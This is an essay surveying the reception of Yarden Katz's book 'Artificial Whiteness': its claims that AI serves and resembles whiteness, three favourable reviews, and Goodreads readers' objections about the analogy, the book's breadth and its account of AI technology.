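# Reception and criticism of Yarden Katz's "Artificial Whiteness"

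## What "Artificial Whiteness" argues

Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness: Politics and Ideology in Artificial Intelligence* (Columbia University Press, 2020) is a critical study of artificial intelligence (AI). Katz argues that AI serves white supremacy and also resembles whiteness, because neither has a stable content of its own. The few published reviews were favourable. The sharpest objections came from readers on Goodreads, a website where the public can rate books.

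Katz earned a PhD in cognitive science at MIT, did academic AI research in the early 2000s, and held a fellowship in systems biology at Harvard Medical School when the book appeared. He says that AI's ambitions puzzled and dismayed him from the beginning, but that it took him years, and other people's scholarship on race, to put into words why.

Katz uses "AI" to mean whatever researchers publish, companies sell and newspapers describe under that name. He is interested in the label's political effects, not in writing a history of the technology.

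### The two claims

In the scholarship Katz draws on, whiteness is a social category that entitles its members to power and resources. Its boundaries shift, and skin colour alone does not settle who belongs. Katz gives the example of his grandfather, a dark-skinned Jew from Algeria. When he reached Palestine in the late 1940s, the Jews already living there did not see him as white. He came closer to being seen as white by marrying a blonde, green-eyed woman, opening a respected shop and openly looking down on people lower in the local hierarchy. Yet the European Jews at the top saw his wife, who was born in Palestine to a Sephardic family from Bulgaria, as a lesser shade of white.

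In the book's introduction, Katz makes two claims about AI and whiteness. The first is that AI "serves whiteness by advancing its imperial and capitalist projects", which include the seizure of land, mass imprisonment, surveillance and free-market policy. The second is that AI does this "by mimicking the structure of whiteness as an ideology". Katz calls AI and whiteness isomorphic, a mathematical term for things that share a structure. In Katz's account, both are hollow, and the powerful fill them to suit their needs.

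The second claim helps to explain the first. Katz grants that financial and legal instruments also prop up white supremacy. He argues that AI is so effective at this partly because it has no fixed content, which lets its promoters adapt it to almost any purpose.

Katz links the two claims by drawing on the scholar Cedric Robinson, who argued that societies built on white supremacy are unstable because people resist, conditions change, and the old justifications stop working. Those in charge then patch the social order with whatever science, law or other learning is available, creating what Robinson called a "makeshift patchwork". The patches may contradict one another, as long as together they keep the same people in power.

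Katz takes his examples from American law. Under English convention, citizenship passed through the father, but seventeenth-century Virginia ruled that the children of enslaved women stayed enslaved, which enlarged the slaveholders' workforce. One drop of African blood made a person black, while Native Americans often had to meet a stricter test of ancestry to count as Indian. Japanese applicants were denied citizenship because they were not "Caucasian", while Indian applicants, whom anthropologists did class as Caucasian, were denied it because they were not "white". No single theory of race explains all of these rules, and Katz argues that one should look instead at whose interests each rule served.

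Katz argues that AI is a patch of this kind, as were eugenics and the measuring of skulls and bodies. It can be useful without being accurate or coherent, so refuting it will not make it go away, a point Katz borrows from Edward Said's study of Western scholarship on the Orient.

### What counted as AI

Katz uses the historical chapters to argue that AI continued to serve power even as its content changed. He calls AI's lack of a stable definition its nebulosity and says it is "a feature, not a bug".

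Katz begins in the 1950s. The mathematician John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. He had considered "cybernetics", an existing name for the study of feedback in animals and machines, but using it would have meant accepting its inventor, Norbert Wiener, as the field's guru. The attendees did not agree on a method or a general theory, but the Pentagon liked the name. Katz analysed grant records from the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, and found that until the early 1970s essentially all of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford. Heinz von Foerster, who ran a cybernetics programme at the University of Illinois, recalled officials telling him they could not fund him unless he was interested in intelligence.

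Researchers responded to this interest by describing their work in military terms. They said computer vision would find enemy ships and speech recognition would help with surveillance. A 1975 document from the Stanford Research Institute ranked possible AI tasks partly by their importance to the Department of Defense.

Practitioners disagreed about what AI was, and a survey of them in the early 1980s collected 143 definitions. The field's methods also changed. A leading 1963 collection of AI papers left out neural networks, programs that fit statistical relationships to examples, as too speculative, but by the early 1990s they were the field's showpiece. Katz finds far more continuity in how AI was promoted. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that a Japanese computing project threatened American dominance, and Feigenbaum told Congress that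 reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". In the 2010s commentators issued much the same warning about China.

The last episode is the relabelling of "big data" as "AI". In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and how far the large internet companies had cooperated. After that, Katz argues, "big data" made people think of someone collecting data about them, whereas "AI" suggested clever machines. The companies' business stayed the same. The Global Big Data Conference, founded in 2013, became the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years. In 2018 Google renamed its research division "Google AI" while saying that its usual work would continue. Katz thinks the new label temporarily drew attention away from surveillance.

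Universities joined in, and MIT is the most concrete example of the service claim. It raised a billion dollars for a new college of computing, including 350 million from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, who spoke of building "ethical AI". At the time, Blackstone was buying up housing around the world, raising rents and evicting tenants who could not pay. Katz connects the talk of ethics to the evictions, arguing that the vague good promised in AI's name lends respectability to the people and institutions responsible for the displacement.

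### Three forgeries

Katz argues that the label "AI," though empty, impresses people because of three "epistemic forgeries," his term for false pictures of knowledge and thought that make AI look authoritative.

The first is that AI captures a universal intelligence, free of any social setting. Katz's example is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s, after Newell had studied how people ran a simulated air-defence centre. The program treated thinking as a search through symbols, as in chess or logic puzzles. Following the scholar Alison Adam, Katz notes that Newell and Simon tested this supposedly general account on a few male, probably white, American college students. A diagram of how people vary, in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, places American culture above French and Chinese, and "student" above "worker" and "hippie". Katz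 reads the order as a ranking that reflects Newell and Simon's own social position, even though their theory was supposed to be independent of social position.

The second forgery is the claim that machines have matched or surpassed human thought. Katz tested it on Show and Tell, a Google program from the 2010s that captioned photographs and, admirers said, could outdo people. He gave it pictures whose meaning depends on history. In one, a Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifts his shirt to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed. The program captioned it "A group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope". In another, US marshals escort Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old black girl, at a newly desegregated school in 1960. The program captioned it "A group of men standing next to each other".

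Katz answers the objection that a program trained on more pictures would do better. He argues that the Bridges photograph does not belong to a visual type that a program could learn from captioned examples, because understanding it requires knowing what was happening in that country at the time. He adds that the people Google paid to judge the captions agreed with each other only 65 percent of the time, so there was no single human judgment for the program to match.

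The third forgery is that a computation, once started, arrives at knowledge on its own, by steps no human can follow. Katz's example is a *New York Times* article in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz imagined a future Google system called "AlphaInfinity". It would cure diseases and solve scientific problems, and people would sit at its feet without understanding why it was always right. Katz compares this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of the market as holding more knowledge than any person or group, and as controlled by nobody. In both cases, he says, a small group sets up the process, decides when it needs fixing, and then disclaims responsibility for the results. In an interview with Sirvent (2020) in *BAR Book Forum*, he said that one of the myths to unlearn is that computers "make decisions" that we are somehow bound to.

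### Why a fairer camera is worse

That myth matters most to Katz in discussions of prison. In the 2010s, a new group of academics and think tanks began to study AI's bias, ethics and social effects. Katz calls them critical AI experts and includes the AI Now Institute at New York University among them. He accuses them of carceral-positive logic, by which he means that they propose reforms that leave policing and prisons in place while making them look progressive.

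Facial recognition is the clearest case. Joy Buolamwini, a black researcher at the MIT Media Lab, reported that widely used software usually failed to find her face in a photograph unless she wore a white mask. For a project called Gender Shades, she and collaborators at Microsoft's research centre gathered photographs of faces and sorted them by country, skin tone and a male or female label. They then ranked commercial systems by how often each labelled the faces correctly as male or female. They took the errors as a sign that the systems represented some groups poorly, particularly black women, and Buolamwini argued that a more diverse workforce at the companies could help fix this.

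Katz objects to this work, which most readers would see as plainly exposing discrimination, because of who makes the software and what it is for. He regards companies such as Microsoft as major suppliers to police, prisons and border agencies. Measuring accuracy across skin tones gives such a company something to improve, and the improved product recognises more people. In *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, an undated interview on the Brazilian website DigiLabour, he said the systems get better at recognising those who are "most criminalized". The reform does not address why the police should be scanning these faces at all. Buolamwini also presented her work with images of Sojourner Truth and Ida B. Wells, black women famous for fighting slavery and lynching, and Katz thinks this lent the companies' products the prestige of the movements these women stood for.

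He points out that Google then sought out homeless black people in Atlanta and collected images of their faces, trying to make its facial recognition work on more skin tones. He also cites a Microsoft-backed firm whose systems help the Israeli military watch Palestinians in the West Bank, and which declared that its technology would not be biased by race or gender. Katz borrows a parallel from the activist and scholar Angela Davis. When male prisoners in Alabama complained that only men had to work in chain gangs, the state moved to put women in them too, so equal treatment meant more punishment.

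Nabil Hassein, whom Katz contrasts with Buolamwini, thought the software's failures could help black people stay partly hidden from the state, at least for a while. Katz also prefers the approach of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles that wants to dismantle police prediction software rather than clean up its data. The group surveyed residents of heavily policed districts, who often asked for food, shelter and places for children to play, as well as an end to the police state.

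### Refusal

Katz argues that a less biased AI strengthens policing, so he also looks for a different kind of AI. He turns to dissenters who held that thought depends on a body and a situation, some of whom spoke of love and of living together. He finds that the military absorbed their ideas as well. An institute that the US Army created at the University of Southern California used them to build mock Iraqi and Afghan homes with virtual inhabitants, where soldiers could train.

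Katz argues that people should refuse AI, withdrawing from it and from the institutions that sustain it instead of trying to improve them. He would dissolve the AI partnerships between universities, companies and the state, and spend their resources on repairing communities and returning land. He does not want "AI for social justice", which he thinks would only give the experts a new reason to exist, or a new academic subfield of critical AI studies. His idea of refusal draws heavily on the scholar Audra Simpson, who holds that refusal can be productive, as the start of another way of acting.

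Katz gives few practical details. He told DigiLabour that he had deliberately left these for "committed collectives" to work out, and that the open questions included whether computation should exist at all.

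## Three favourable reviews and what they praised

Jasmine Clark, Gregory Laynor and an essayist for the online magazine Public Books reviewed *Artificial Whiteness* favourably. They praised Katz's history of the label "AI" and his criticism of the institutions behind it. None of them discussed the book's closing demand that people refuse AI.

### A librarian on the universities

Clark, who works at Temple University Libraries, reviewed the book in 2021 for *College & Research Libraries*, a journal for academic librarians. She wrote as a Black woman in digital scholarship, the use of computing to carry out and publish research. A key lesson she took from Katz was how much universities had contributed to AI's ethical failures. In her summary, scholars seeking to make a name for themselves and research centres seeking money made a show of ethical concern while pushing AI forward, and ignored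 plenty of evidence that earlier technologies had deepened inequality.

Katz meant readers to notice this. In his preface he calls the book partly a tale about the American academy and complains of academics' "depressing willingness" to serve empire and the corporate world. Clark saw scholars around her repeating many of the same mistakes, and she thought the problems reached well beyond AI. Her testimony from inside a university supports Katz's claim that AI serves the powerful, but it gives less support to his claim that AI resembles whiteness. If universities behave this way in digital scholarship generally, a special likeness between AI and whiteness isn't needed to explain why they do so with AI. Clark did not mention this difficulty or the resemblance itself.

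She also praised the writing as concise, well organised and easy to read, even for people who know little about AI. Katz covers a wide range of complicated subjects in 234 pages, not counting the notes. She thought his practical examples left no room for confusion about terms such as white supremacy and imperialism, and she recommended the book to any librarian who supports AI research.

Clark's praise for Katz's clarity is fair when applied to his definition of white supremacy, which he takes from the legal scholar Cheryl Harris. She describes a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, ideas of white superiority are widespread, consciously or not, and institutions re-enact white dominance every day. But Katz deliberately gives no definition of his own for "AI", the other side of his comparison. Clark also accepted his view that politics explains some of the boundaries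 between AI and neighbouring fields such as cybernetics, without examining the technical differences.

### A method from literary criticism

Gregory Laynor, of Thomas Jefferson University, reviewed the book for *Information & Culture*, a journal on the history of information. He began by saying that there were already more books and reports on algorithmic bias and "AI for good" than anyone could read in a lifetime. He praised Katz for asking why so many had suddenly appeared, and called the book a "much-needed challenge" to the mystique of the AI label.

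Laynor granted that Katz's way of answering "might seem outlandish". Katz draws on Toni Morrison, Herman Melville, W. E. B. Du Bois and Cedric Robinson, who rarely appear in books on computing. He takes his method from Morrison, the novelist and critic. She urged critics who were arguing about whether the great works of Western literature were universal to ask instead how a text passes as universal, and where it slips and reveals its author's position. Katz asks the same questions about computer programs. When he reads Newell and Simon's diagram, for example, he is looking for such a slip. The approach is less strange than it sounds, at least for programs whose makers attached a theory of human thought to them.

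Laynor's review is less helpful on the resemblance claim. Laynor writes that AI gets its significance and changing shape "only from the need to maintain relations of power". The quoted words come from the book, where Katz uses them to describe whiteness. His next sentence says that AI reproduces this quality, so Laynor has not misrepresented his view. But a sceptic would want an argument for the step from whiteness to AI, and the review leaves that step out. Laynor also summarises the three epistemic forgeries in about a sentence each and does not examine the programs Katz uses to illustrate them.

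### The campaign against predictive policing

Laynor especially liked the section on the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which opposes surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Katz told Black Agenda Report that he could not have written the book without the work of activists and organisers.

The coalition says on its web page *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* that it formed in 2011. It began as a campaign against a programme that let local police open secret intelligence files on people for harmless behaviour, such as taking photographs in public. Later it also campaigned against predictive policing, in which police use data to choose places and people for extra attention. The LAPD had two such programmes. Operation LASER ran on software from the data firm Palantir, and PredPol was a commercial product that professors at the University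 of California, Los Angeles, had developed in close collaboration with the police.

Many of the organisers are volunteers who live in heavily policed districts. They challenge officials at city hearings and officers on the street, and they also work through the mathematics. According to Katz, their 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, explained PredPol's main equation and traced the history of the model. The academics who developed it, some of them anthropologists, had first modelled how humans forage. They then adapted the work to predict insurgents' behaviour in Iraq for the US military, and later applied it to crime in Los Angeles and other cities.

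Katz's case against the critical AI experts depends on contrasting them with this coalition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute published *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, a study of police departments already under federal investigation. The study warned that their records would corrupt any predictive software trained on them. Katz admits that AI Now called the bias systemic and offered no simple technical fix, but he objects that it faulted the New Orleans police for failing to clean up their Palantir system, not for having one. An earlier AI Now framework had proposed that outside experts audit the software public agencies buy. Hamid Khan of the coalition told Katz that cleaner data was impossible because the data recorded racist policing, which he summarised as "racism in, racism out". Khan wanted people to ask who decides what a crime is, and who profits from the answer.

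The passages Katz quotes support him on this point. AI Now wrote that software trained on such records was unreliable "without extensive independent auditing", which implies that audited software might be acceptable. His larger accusation, that these centres end up serving the prison system, is harder to prove, and others on the left judge them more kindly. In *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, a survey of left-wing critiques of AI, Aradau and Bunz (2022) place AI Now among the organisations trying to build "counter-power" and make AI systems accountable to the communities they affect. They recognise, as Katz does, that a less biased tool is still a tool for watching people, and that the institutes depend on funders, donors and universities. But they leave open whether fixing a system's flaws merely prolongs it or can change it. Katz thinks it prolongs the system, and Laynor repeats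 his warning without asking whether he is right.

Events in Los Angeles partly support each side. The LAPD ended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the coalition credits its own organising. The coalition, the most uncompromising group in Katz's book, aimed to end the programmes, and its 2018 report explicitly declined to seek more "oversight" of the police. Yet in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*, the news site MuckRock reported that the coalition had asked the inspector general's office for a review, and that the office then examined both programmes.

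What replaced the old programmes fits Katz's argument better, because Katz had written about old projects surviving under progressive new names. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, an article on the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project's website by people involved in the campaign, describes the replacements. The LAPD announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing" and promised efficiency and accountability. PredPol's owners renamed it Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing".

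The coalition has since focused on land. In Black Agenda Report, members recall investigating whether a predictive "hot spot" had contributed to the police killing of a man on Skid Row, a district of Los Angeles. They found that the institutions that shaped police violence included property developers, nonprofits, academics and the US military. The coalition's 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, examined how police data relates to property development and displacement.

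### From whiteness to white-supremacist violence

The third reviewer, too, was impressed by Katz's discussion of land. The review, *The Manifest Destiny of Computing*, is an essay for general readers in Public Books that also covers Talia Lavin and Tyler Stovall. In *Culture Warlords*, Lavin describes how she entered white supremacists' online circles in disguise. Stovall, a historian, argues in *White Freedom* that modern ideas of liberty and race developed together, so that being free came to mean being white.

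The essayist is probably Jessie Daniels, a sociologist at Hunter College in New York, because a note on the essayist's own idea of "globally networked white supremacy" cites her book *Cyber Racism*. The essay cites a newspaper article from June 2021, so it appeared then or later. Data & Society, a research centre that Katz criticises alongside AI Now, lists Daniels as an affiliate. If she wrote the essay, she was generous to a critic of her own colleagues, though the essay never mentions his criticism of the centre.

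The essayist praises Katz partly for addressing a subject that other writers on technology neglect. The essayist suggests searching the books on any list of essential technology reading for "race", "racism" or "white supremacy", and reports that there are always zero results. Katz also convinces the essayist that whiteness and AI are both concerned with acquiring land. The essayist has strong evidence for this in the case of whiteness. Under the Homestead Act, the US government gave some 246 million acres of Indigenous land to more than 1.5 million white families between 1862 and 1934. Around 46 million white American adults descend from those families.

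The evidence that AI itself is concerned with land is Katz's research into the donors behind prestigious centres, such as the Blackstone chief who gave money to MIT. These gifts are weak evidence, because landlords and investors would want land whether or not a college of computing existed.

The Public Books essayist then goes further than Katz. For some years the essayist has kept a spreadsheet with columns for attacks by white supremacists, developments in digital technology, and press commentary on either. The first column includes the 2011 attacks in Norway, which killed 77 people, and the murder of nine worshippers at a black church in Charleston in 2015. In the same decade, companies revived and rebranded AI. From the spreadsheet and the three books, the essayist concludes that the violence and the white supremacy built into technology are "perhaps the same", and that if they are not,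 they might as well be.

Katz does not make that claim. He writes mainly about courts, banks, police forces and universities, and argues that once open racism became harder to defend, white supremacy continued through lending practices and ideas of merit in schools. A gunman in a church is part of the same history, but a theory of how respectable institutions work does not explain his actions.

The spreadsheet of attacks does not connect AI to the violence either. The essayist chose the entries, and admits that no agency keeps a full count of such violence worldwide. AI and the violence may have little to do with each other even though both grew over the same ten years, and the essayist traces none of the attacks to an AI system. Lavin does supply a mechanism, arguing that Google, Facebook, Twitter and Telegram let neo-Nazis find and radicalise one another, and that hate is profitable. But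 people can find and radicalise one another in ordinary chat groups, without AI. The essayist also mildly objects to Lavin that the movement was already forming on early websites and discussion boards in the 1990s. That was long before the rebranding of AI that supposedly played a part. The essayist does not propose that recommendation software pushes extremist posts towards new readers, which researchers could test.

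Later the essayist is more careful, calling violent white-supremacist ideology and whiteness "close cousins" but not identical. That leaves even less reason to equate AI with the violence, since AI would then resemble only whiteness. The essay ends with the milder idea that AI and whiteness are intertwined in the service of empire, which is Katz's own position.

The essay's opening has a smaller problem. To show how persistent racist imagery is in the promotion of AI, the essayist quotes "one proponent" who imagines robots replacing slaves, and then the physicist Max Tegmark on humanity becoming master of its destiny in the cosmos. In Katz's book both quotations come from Tegmark, so a reader of the essay could easily mistake one enthusiast for two. The point does not depend on these quotations, because the essayist also cites a scholarly article on the whiteness of AI.

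### Agreement about the institutions

All three reviewers accepted Katz's account of who paid for AI and what the funders wanted. This is the easiest part of the book to accept, because he cites grants, donors and renamed conferences that a reader can look up. None of them challenged his claim that AI resembles whiteness. Clark passed over it, Laynor restated it, and the Public Books essayist agreed that whiteness and AI are both useful to imperial power because they are hard to define.

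None of the three reviewers asked whether other vague terms would fit Katz's argument just as well. "Innovation" and "national security" also attract money and change meaning to suit whoever is using them, as "big data" did before "AI" replaced it. The reviewers also didn't look closely at his test of Google's captioning program or his history of neural networks, but they were writing for librarians, historians of information and general readers, who might not have expected them to.

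The publisher's endorsements are weaker evidence of the book's reception than the reviews, because publishers ask for them to sell books. George Lipsitz, a scholar of whiteness whom Katz quotes in the book, called it "timely, compelling, persuasive, and eye-opening", and one bookseller printed his words under the heading "Trade Review". He also wrote, using Katz's own phrase, that whiteness provides AI's "organizing logic". Britt Rusert, who has written on science in early African American culture, praised Katz for showing how universities' claims to neutrality and benevolence help shield fields like AI from public scrutiny. The retailer Fishpond carries both endorsements.

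When Katz announced the book on a mailing list in September 2020, Joy Lisi Rankin, who led research on gender, race and power in AI at the AI Now Institute, replied that it was "sorely needed". She was just ordering her copy, so she had probably not yet read its criticism of the institute.

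## Objections to the whiteness analogy, the breadth and the account of AI technology

Most of the objections to *Artificial Whiteness* came from members of the public on Goodreads, who raised questions that the three published reviewers had not addressed. Even so, 28 of the 31 people who rated the book there gave it three stars or more. The harshest review came from David Wineberg, who posted it in August 2020, three months before publication.

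### "But white?"

Wineberg agrees with Katz that surveillance and policing are traditionally racist, that predictive policing targets black neighbourhoods, and that AI serves American military and business interests. But he writes that the Pentagon has always poured money into universities and that technology has always served whoever pays for it, and he twice asks, "But white?" He thinks Katz could not show true racism and so added imperialism and capitalism to the charge.

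In Wineberg's view, Katz comes closest to showing this with the cover of *The Fifth Generation* (1983), in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned about Japan's AI project. The cover shows the Statue of Liberty with a Japanese woman's face, a geisha's make-up and hairstyle, and a robotic arm holding the torch. Katz reads it as an old white-supremacist story in which a foreign enemy takes over a white woman's body and men, here American computer experts, must defend her. He also quotes a letter in which McCorduck suggested pitching the book to publishers with "a hellish vision" of a Japanese victory and "a celestial vision" of an American one. The campaign helped increase the Pentagon's AI budget. By 1992 Japan was giving its software away because nobody would buy it.

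The cover is good evidence that two promoters of AI used racial fear to win support, but weak evidence about AI in general, because a publisher could have put the same face on a book about Japanese cars. But Katz also quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who in 1986 looked forward to a "mechanical slave" that would make everybody rich. He also quotes the question "Why is Africa dark?", which Google used to promote its expansion there and which meant that few Africans had its phones. Wineberg mentions the talk of slaves but does not count it as evidence.

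Katz's definition ties whiteness to empire and capital. He says in his introduction that the scholars he follows had already tied it to land and unfree labour. But if whatever advances American empire and capital also serves whiteness, then a great many things serve whiteness. Wineberg makes this point about farmland. Katz reports that Harvard has spent about a billion dollars on farms around the world, some of which displaced local people. Wineberg replies that by that measure one could condemn everything the universities do, including paying Katz. Calling AI "white" therefore adds something only through Katz's further claim that AI and whiteness share a structure.

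### How far the likeness goes

Vagueness also serves the powerful in cases other than AI and whiteness. "National security" is one example, and Katz himself gives another when he quotes an activist who called Harvard's holdings a "nebulous farmland network" and remarks that the universities' opaque finances resemble their AI initiatives.

Katz also says that people invested in AI react to criticism with "white fragility", Robin DiAngelo's term for white people's anger when someone names their privilege. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill asked in a report to a British research council what distinguished AI from ordinary automation, and researchers later blamed him for cuts to their funding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had compared AI to alchemy, met with contempt. But neither man had said anything about whiteness, as Katz admits, and researchers can have ordinary reasons to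 get angry about losing grants.

Katz also hears a "white voice" in the experts' optimism. He takes the phrase from Boots Riley's film *Sorry to Bother You* (2018), in which a black telemarketer learns to sound as if his bills were paid. Katz lists nine cheerful statements about AI, including a promise of unbiased robot judges and career advice for children. These statements certainly have that tone. But Katz also quotes the historian Robin D. G. Kelley, who says that this voice masks "a specific class position", so class alone may explain why professors and executives sound so comfortable.

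A better basis for the analogy is that AI researchers, like race scientists before them, offered theories of what human beings are. "National security" offers no such theory, but economics and behaviourist psychology both offer one, and Katz himself traces part of AI's picture of the mind to those two fields.

The largest difference is that whiteness sorts people, while the AI label mostly sorts research projects and products. Cheryl Harris, whose definition of white supremacy Katz uses, describes how her grandmother passed as white at work in Chicago in the 1930s. Passing got her a job closed to black women but did her great psychological harm. As late as the 1950s, American courts treated calling a white person black as defamation, but not the reverse. A laboratory that needs the AI label can rename itself, as Google's did, without its staff having to hide their families.

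The media scholar Wendy Chun had made a related but more cautious comparison in *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race* (2009), which asks what race does instead of what it is. One of her examples is Charles Davenport, a leader of American eugenics, who thought of people as a farmer thinks of livestock and called babies "the world's most valuable crop". He used race as a tool for deciding who should breed with whom. Segregation and laws against mixed marriage then helped to keep apart the populations that such science treated as natural. Chun calls "race as technology" a simile, which she says asserts a likeness "but not identity".

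In a note on Chun's essay, Katz welcomes the idea of race as a flexible tool but rejects the inference that creative individuals could therefore put racial categories to liberating uses. He argues that individuals cannot simply repurpose whiteness, because violent institutions give it its force. Chun likens race to a technology, but Katz's own comparison runs the other way, from AI to whiteness. He also claims a closer likeness than Chun does. If AI and whiteness were strictly isomorphic, every part and relation in one would have a counterpart in the other, but Katz names no counterpart in AI to ancestry or to the legal right to exclude people. His evidence supports a partial likeness, like the one Chun draws.

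The partial likeness still helps in thinking about reform. Katz told DigiLabour that AI experts had talked first about "ethics", then about "bias", and most recently about "power", changing their vocabulary as protest made the old terms look inadequate. With facial recognition, they first wanted to fix the software, then came to support a ban after activists demanded one. Katz sees this as the same kind of patching that lets white supremacy survive criticism. Experts who had sincerely changed their minds would have done the same thing. To tell the difference, Katz asks whether they now question prisons and policing as institutions. He points out that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still refused to support a ban on private uses of the software.

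### Would any dominant group do the same?

In February 2022 a Goodreads reader called Tom objected that Katz had given a general problem too narrow a name. He wrote that some Chinese companies claim to sell facial recognition designed to pick out Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in a country where Han people hold most of the money and power. Tom concluded that any ethnic group in control of a state will use AI to protect its position, and he considers such self-protection as old as clans and tribes. Another reader, in April 2021, agreed with most of the book but thought its view of the police and the state came from particular American contexts and might not apply everywhere.

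The second complaint is only partly fair. Katz writes about Israeli checkpoints, Brazilian land grabs and British AI policy as well as American prisons. But his case against reforming police software rests mainly on American examples, and he says he takes his idea of whiteness from writers discussing an American context.

Tom's example is harder for Katz. China appears in the book mainly as a rival that American officials and journalists use to frighten one another. In 2018, *MIT Technology Review* warned that China might reinvent the microchip and so threaten American strength. Katz describes the contest as one between empires, and in his last chapter he lists China among the places where people live under surveillance. So he does not think that only white people build oppressive systems, but he needs a reason to call a Chinese system a technology of whiteness.

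Katz comes closest to one in a passage about Ghana, where Google opened an AI laboratory in Accra. He cites the anthropologist Jemima Pierre, who argues that white supremacy still shapes Ghana even though few white people live there. Her argument is persuasive for a former British colony dealing with an American company, but it doesn't easily apply to Chinese companies selling to Chinese police.

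*Race as a technology*, by the sociologist Alana Lentin, offers a way to extend the argument. It builds on the philosopher Falguni Sheth, who thinks that states use race to manage people they regard as "unruly". The state first treats a group as a threat, then turns the threat into a classification, and then makes the classification look natural. Sheth's main example is the treatment of Muslims in the war on terror. On this view, states can use race even in places not anchored in European rule, though Lentin holds that European rule has always shaped race.

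A defender of Katz could describe the surveillance of Uighurs fairly accurately in these terms, but that would show only that the Chinese state treats Uighurs as a race. To show that whiteness is involved, one would have to trace how European ideas or institutions shaped the Chinese policy, which Katz does not attempt. Lentin quotes a reviewer of her own book who suggests that studies of nation-making in the global South might complicate the focus on whiteness.

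Tom's objection therefore succeeds against Katz's broadest statement, that whiteness is "the organizing logic of AI". It is weaker against Katz's history of American AI, which contains most of his evidence. Tom's alternative cannot explain why the Pentagon preferred "AI" to "cybernetics", because it appeals to a habit as old as tribes.

Tom also objects that taking money from bad companies does not make programmers bad people, and that many of them would love to help the environment. Katz told DigiLabour, however, that making facial recognition less biased does harm "whatever the intentions of individuals doing this work".

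### Why there are biologists in the book

Clark found the book concise, but Colin Post, writing on Goodreads in February 2026, called its organisation "a bit of a mess". He gave the main point five stars out of five but complained that Katz keeps repeating it and that chapter 5 is basically the introduction again. He is mostly right, because a reader who reaches that chapter already knows both of Katz's claims about whiteness. The chapter does add the history of American race law and a section on Black in AI, a group that wants more black people in the field and takes sponsorship from Google and Microsoft.

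Post also could not see why chapter 6 discusses the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In that chapter, Katz considers whether a better science of the mind could achieve what was promised of AI without serving the same interests. He includes Maturana and Varela because their theory looks so unlike the AI he criticises.

Maturana and Varela used the word autopoiesis, meaning self-making, for the way a living cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the membrane that keeps it a cell. Katz explains how this undermines the idea that an organism is a machine that processes information. A cell needs proteins to keep its DNA intact and readable, so the instructions for making proteins cannot lie in the DNA alone, although biologists commonly say that DNA holds them. Maturana and Varela later wrote about societies, saying that without love, by which they meant accepting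 other people, there is no social life.

Katz then traces how people used the theory of autopoiesis. Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile who went to prison after the 1973 coup, took it up in California with the computer scientist Terry Winograd. They wanted computers to open up "new ways of being", and their example was an office program called The Coordinator. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman pointed out that managers could use it to assign tasks and supervise their workers, but not the other way round. The economist Milan Zeleny saw autopoiesis as a model of the free market. The military analyst Andrew Ilachinski simulated battles between "Reds" and "Blues" and called some of them "autopoietic skirmishes" because the formation held steady while the soldiers in it kept moving.

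Related work in robotics also found commercial and military uses. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that had no central plan and reacted directly to their surroundings. Some critics of AI had hoped this approach would be an alternative. His company sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a robot that the US military used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Wineberg complained that Katz goes off on tangents in search of an AI that isn't white, and that "nothing comes of it". Katz more or less concludes the same. He needs the chapter on this search because a reader could otherwise answer his call to refuse AI by proposing a kinder version. But he could have made the point with fewer cases, and they prove less than he wants. An army can use good ideas, as it uses medicine, without discrediting them. Katz reasonably concludes that a new theory needs different social structures around it, but someone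 could accept that, change the institutions and keep the research.

### Can there be a forgery without an original?

Wineberg also objects to the word "forgery". He says it implies that there is a true way of doing things which AI illegally copies, and that Katz never says what that way is.

The word "forgery" is easy to defend. Katz took it from Cedric Robinson's *Forgeries of Memory and Meaning*, a study of how theatre, film and racial science invented false pictures of black people. A forgery in this sense is something made up that passes for knowledge. It doesn't need an original, just as someone can forge a letter from Napoleon without having a real one to copy.

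Katz answers the demand for a true version with a point borrowed from Edward Said. Said did not think the truth would make Orientalism disappear, and he wanted readers to study Orientalism as a sign of European power over the East. Katz treats AI the same way. He does not believe it was ever an attempt at a truthful account of human thought, so he feels no duty to supply a better one. For the same reason, he objects in a note to people who dismiss AI as "hype", since that label leaves unexplained who keeps the field going and why.

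This is a good answer to anyone who expects Katz to design an improved AI, but it doesn't help settle whether the supposed forgeries are false. A true statement can also serve the powerful, and that doesn't make it a forgery. Katz seems to know this, because he spends much of a chapter arguing that AI programs fell short of human thought.

### Testing the second forgery

The Goodreads readers did not examine that argument closely. It is worth testing again, because the part of the book that later events could most easily challenge is Katz's discussion of the second forgery he identifies, the claim that machines match or surpass human thought.

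Besides the captioning program, Katz discusses game-playing systems from Google's DeepMind. One learned Atari video games from the equivalent of about 38 days of play, but a person with two hours' practice could still beat it at games that needed long-term planning. It could only pursue the highest score, the goal it had trained on, whereas a person can decide to lose as fast as possible. AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go, would probably have needed retraining to play on a board of a different size. Katz concluded that the promise of human-level intelligence "always proves too grand". Wineberg, despite his hostility, largely agreed, writing in 2020 that "so far, not much works."

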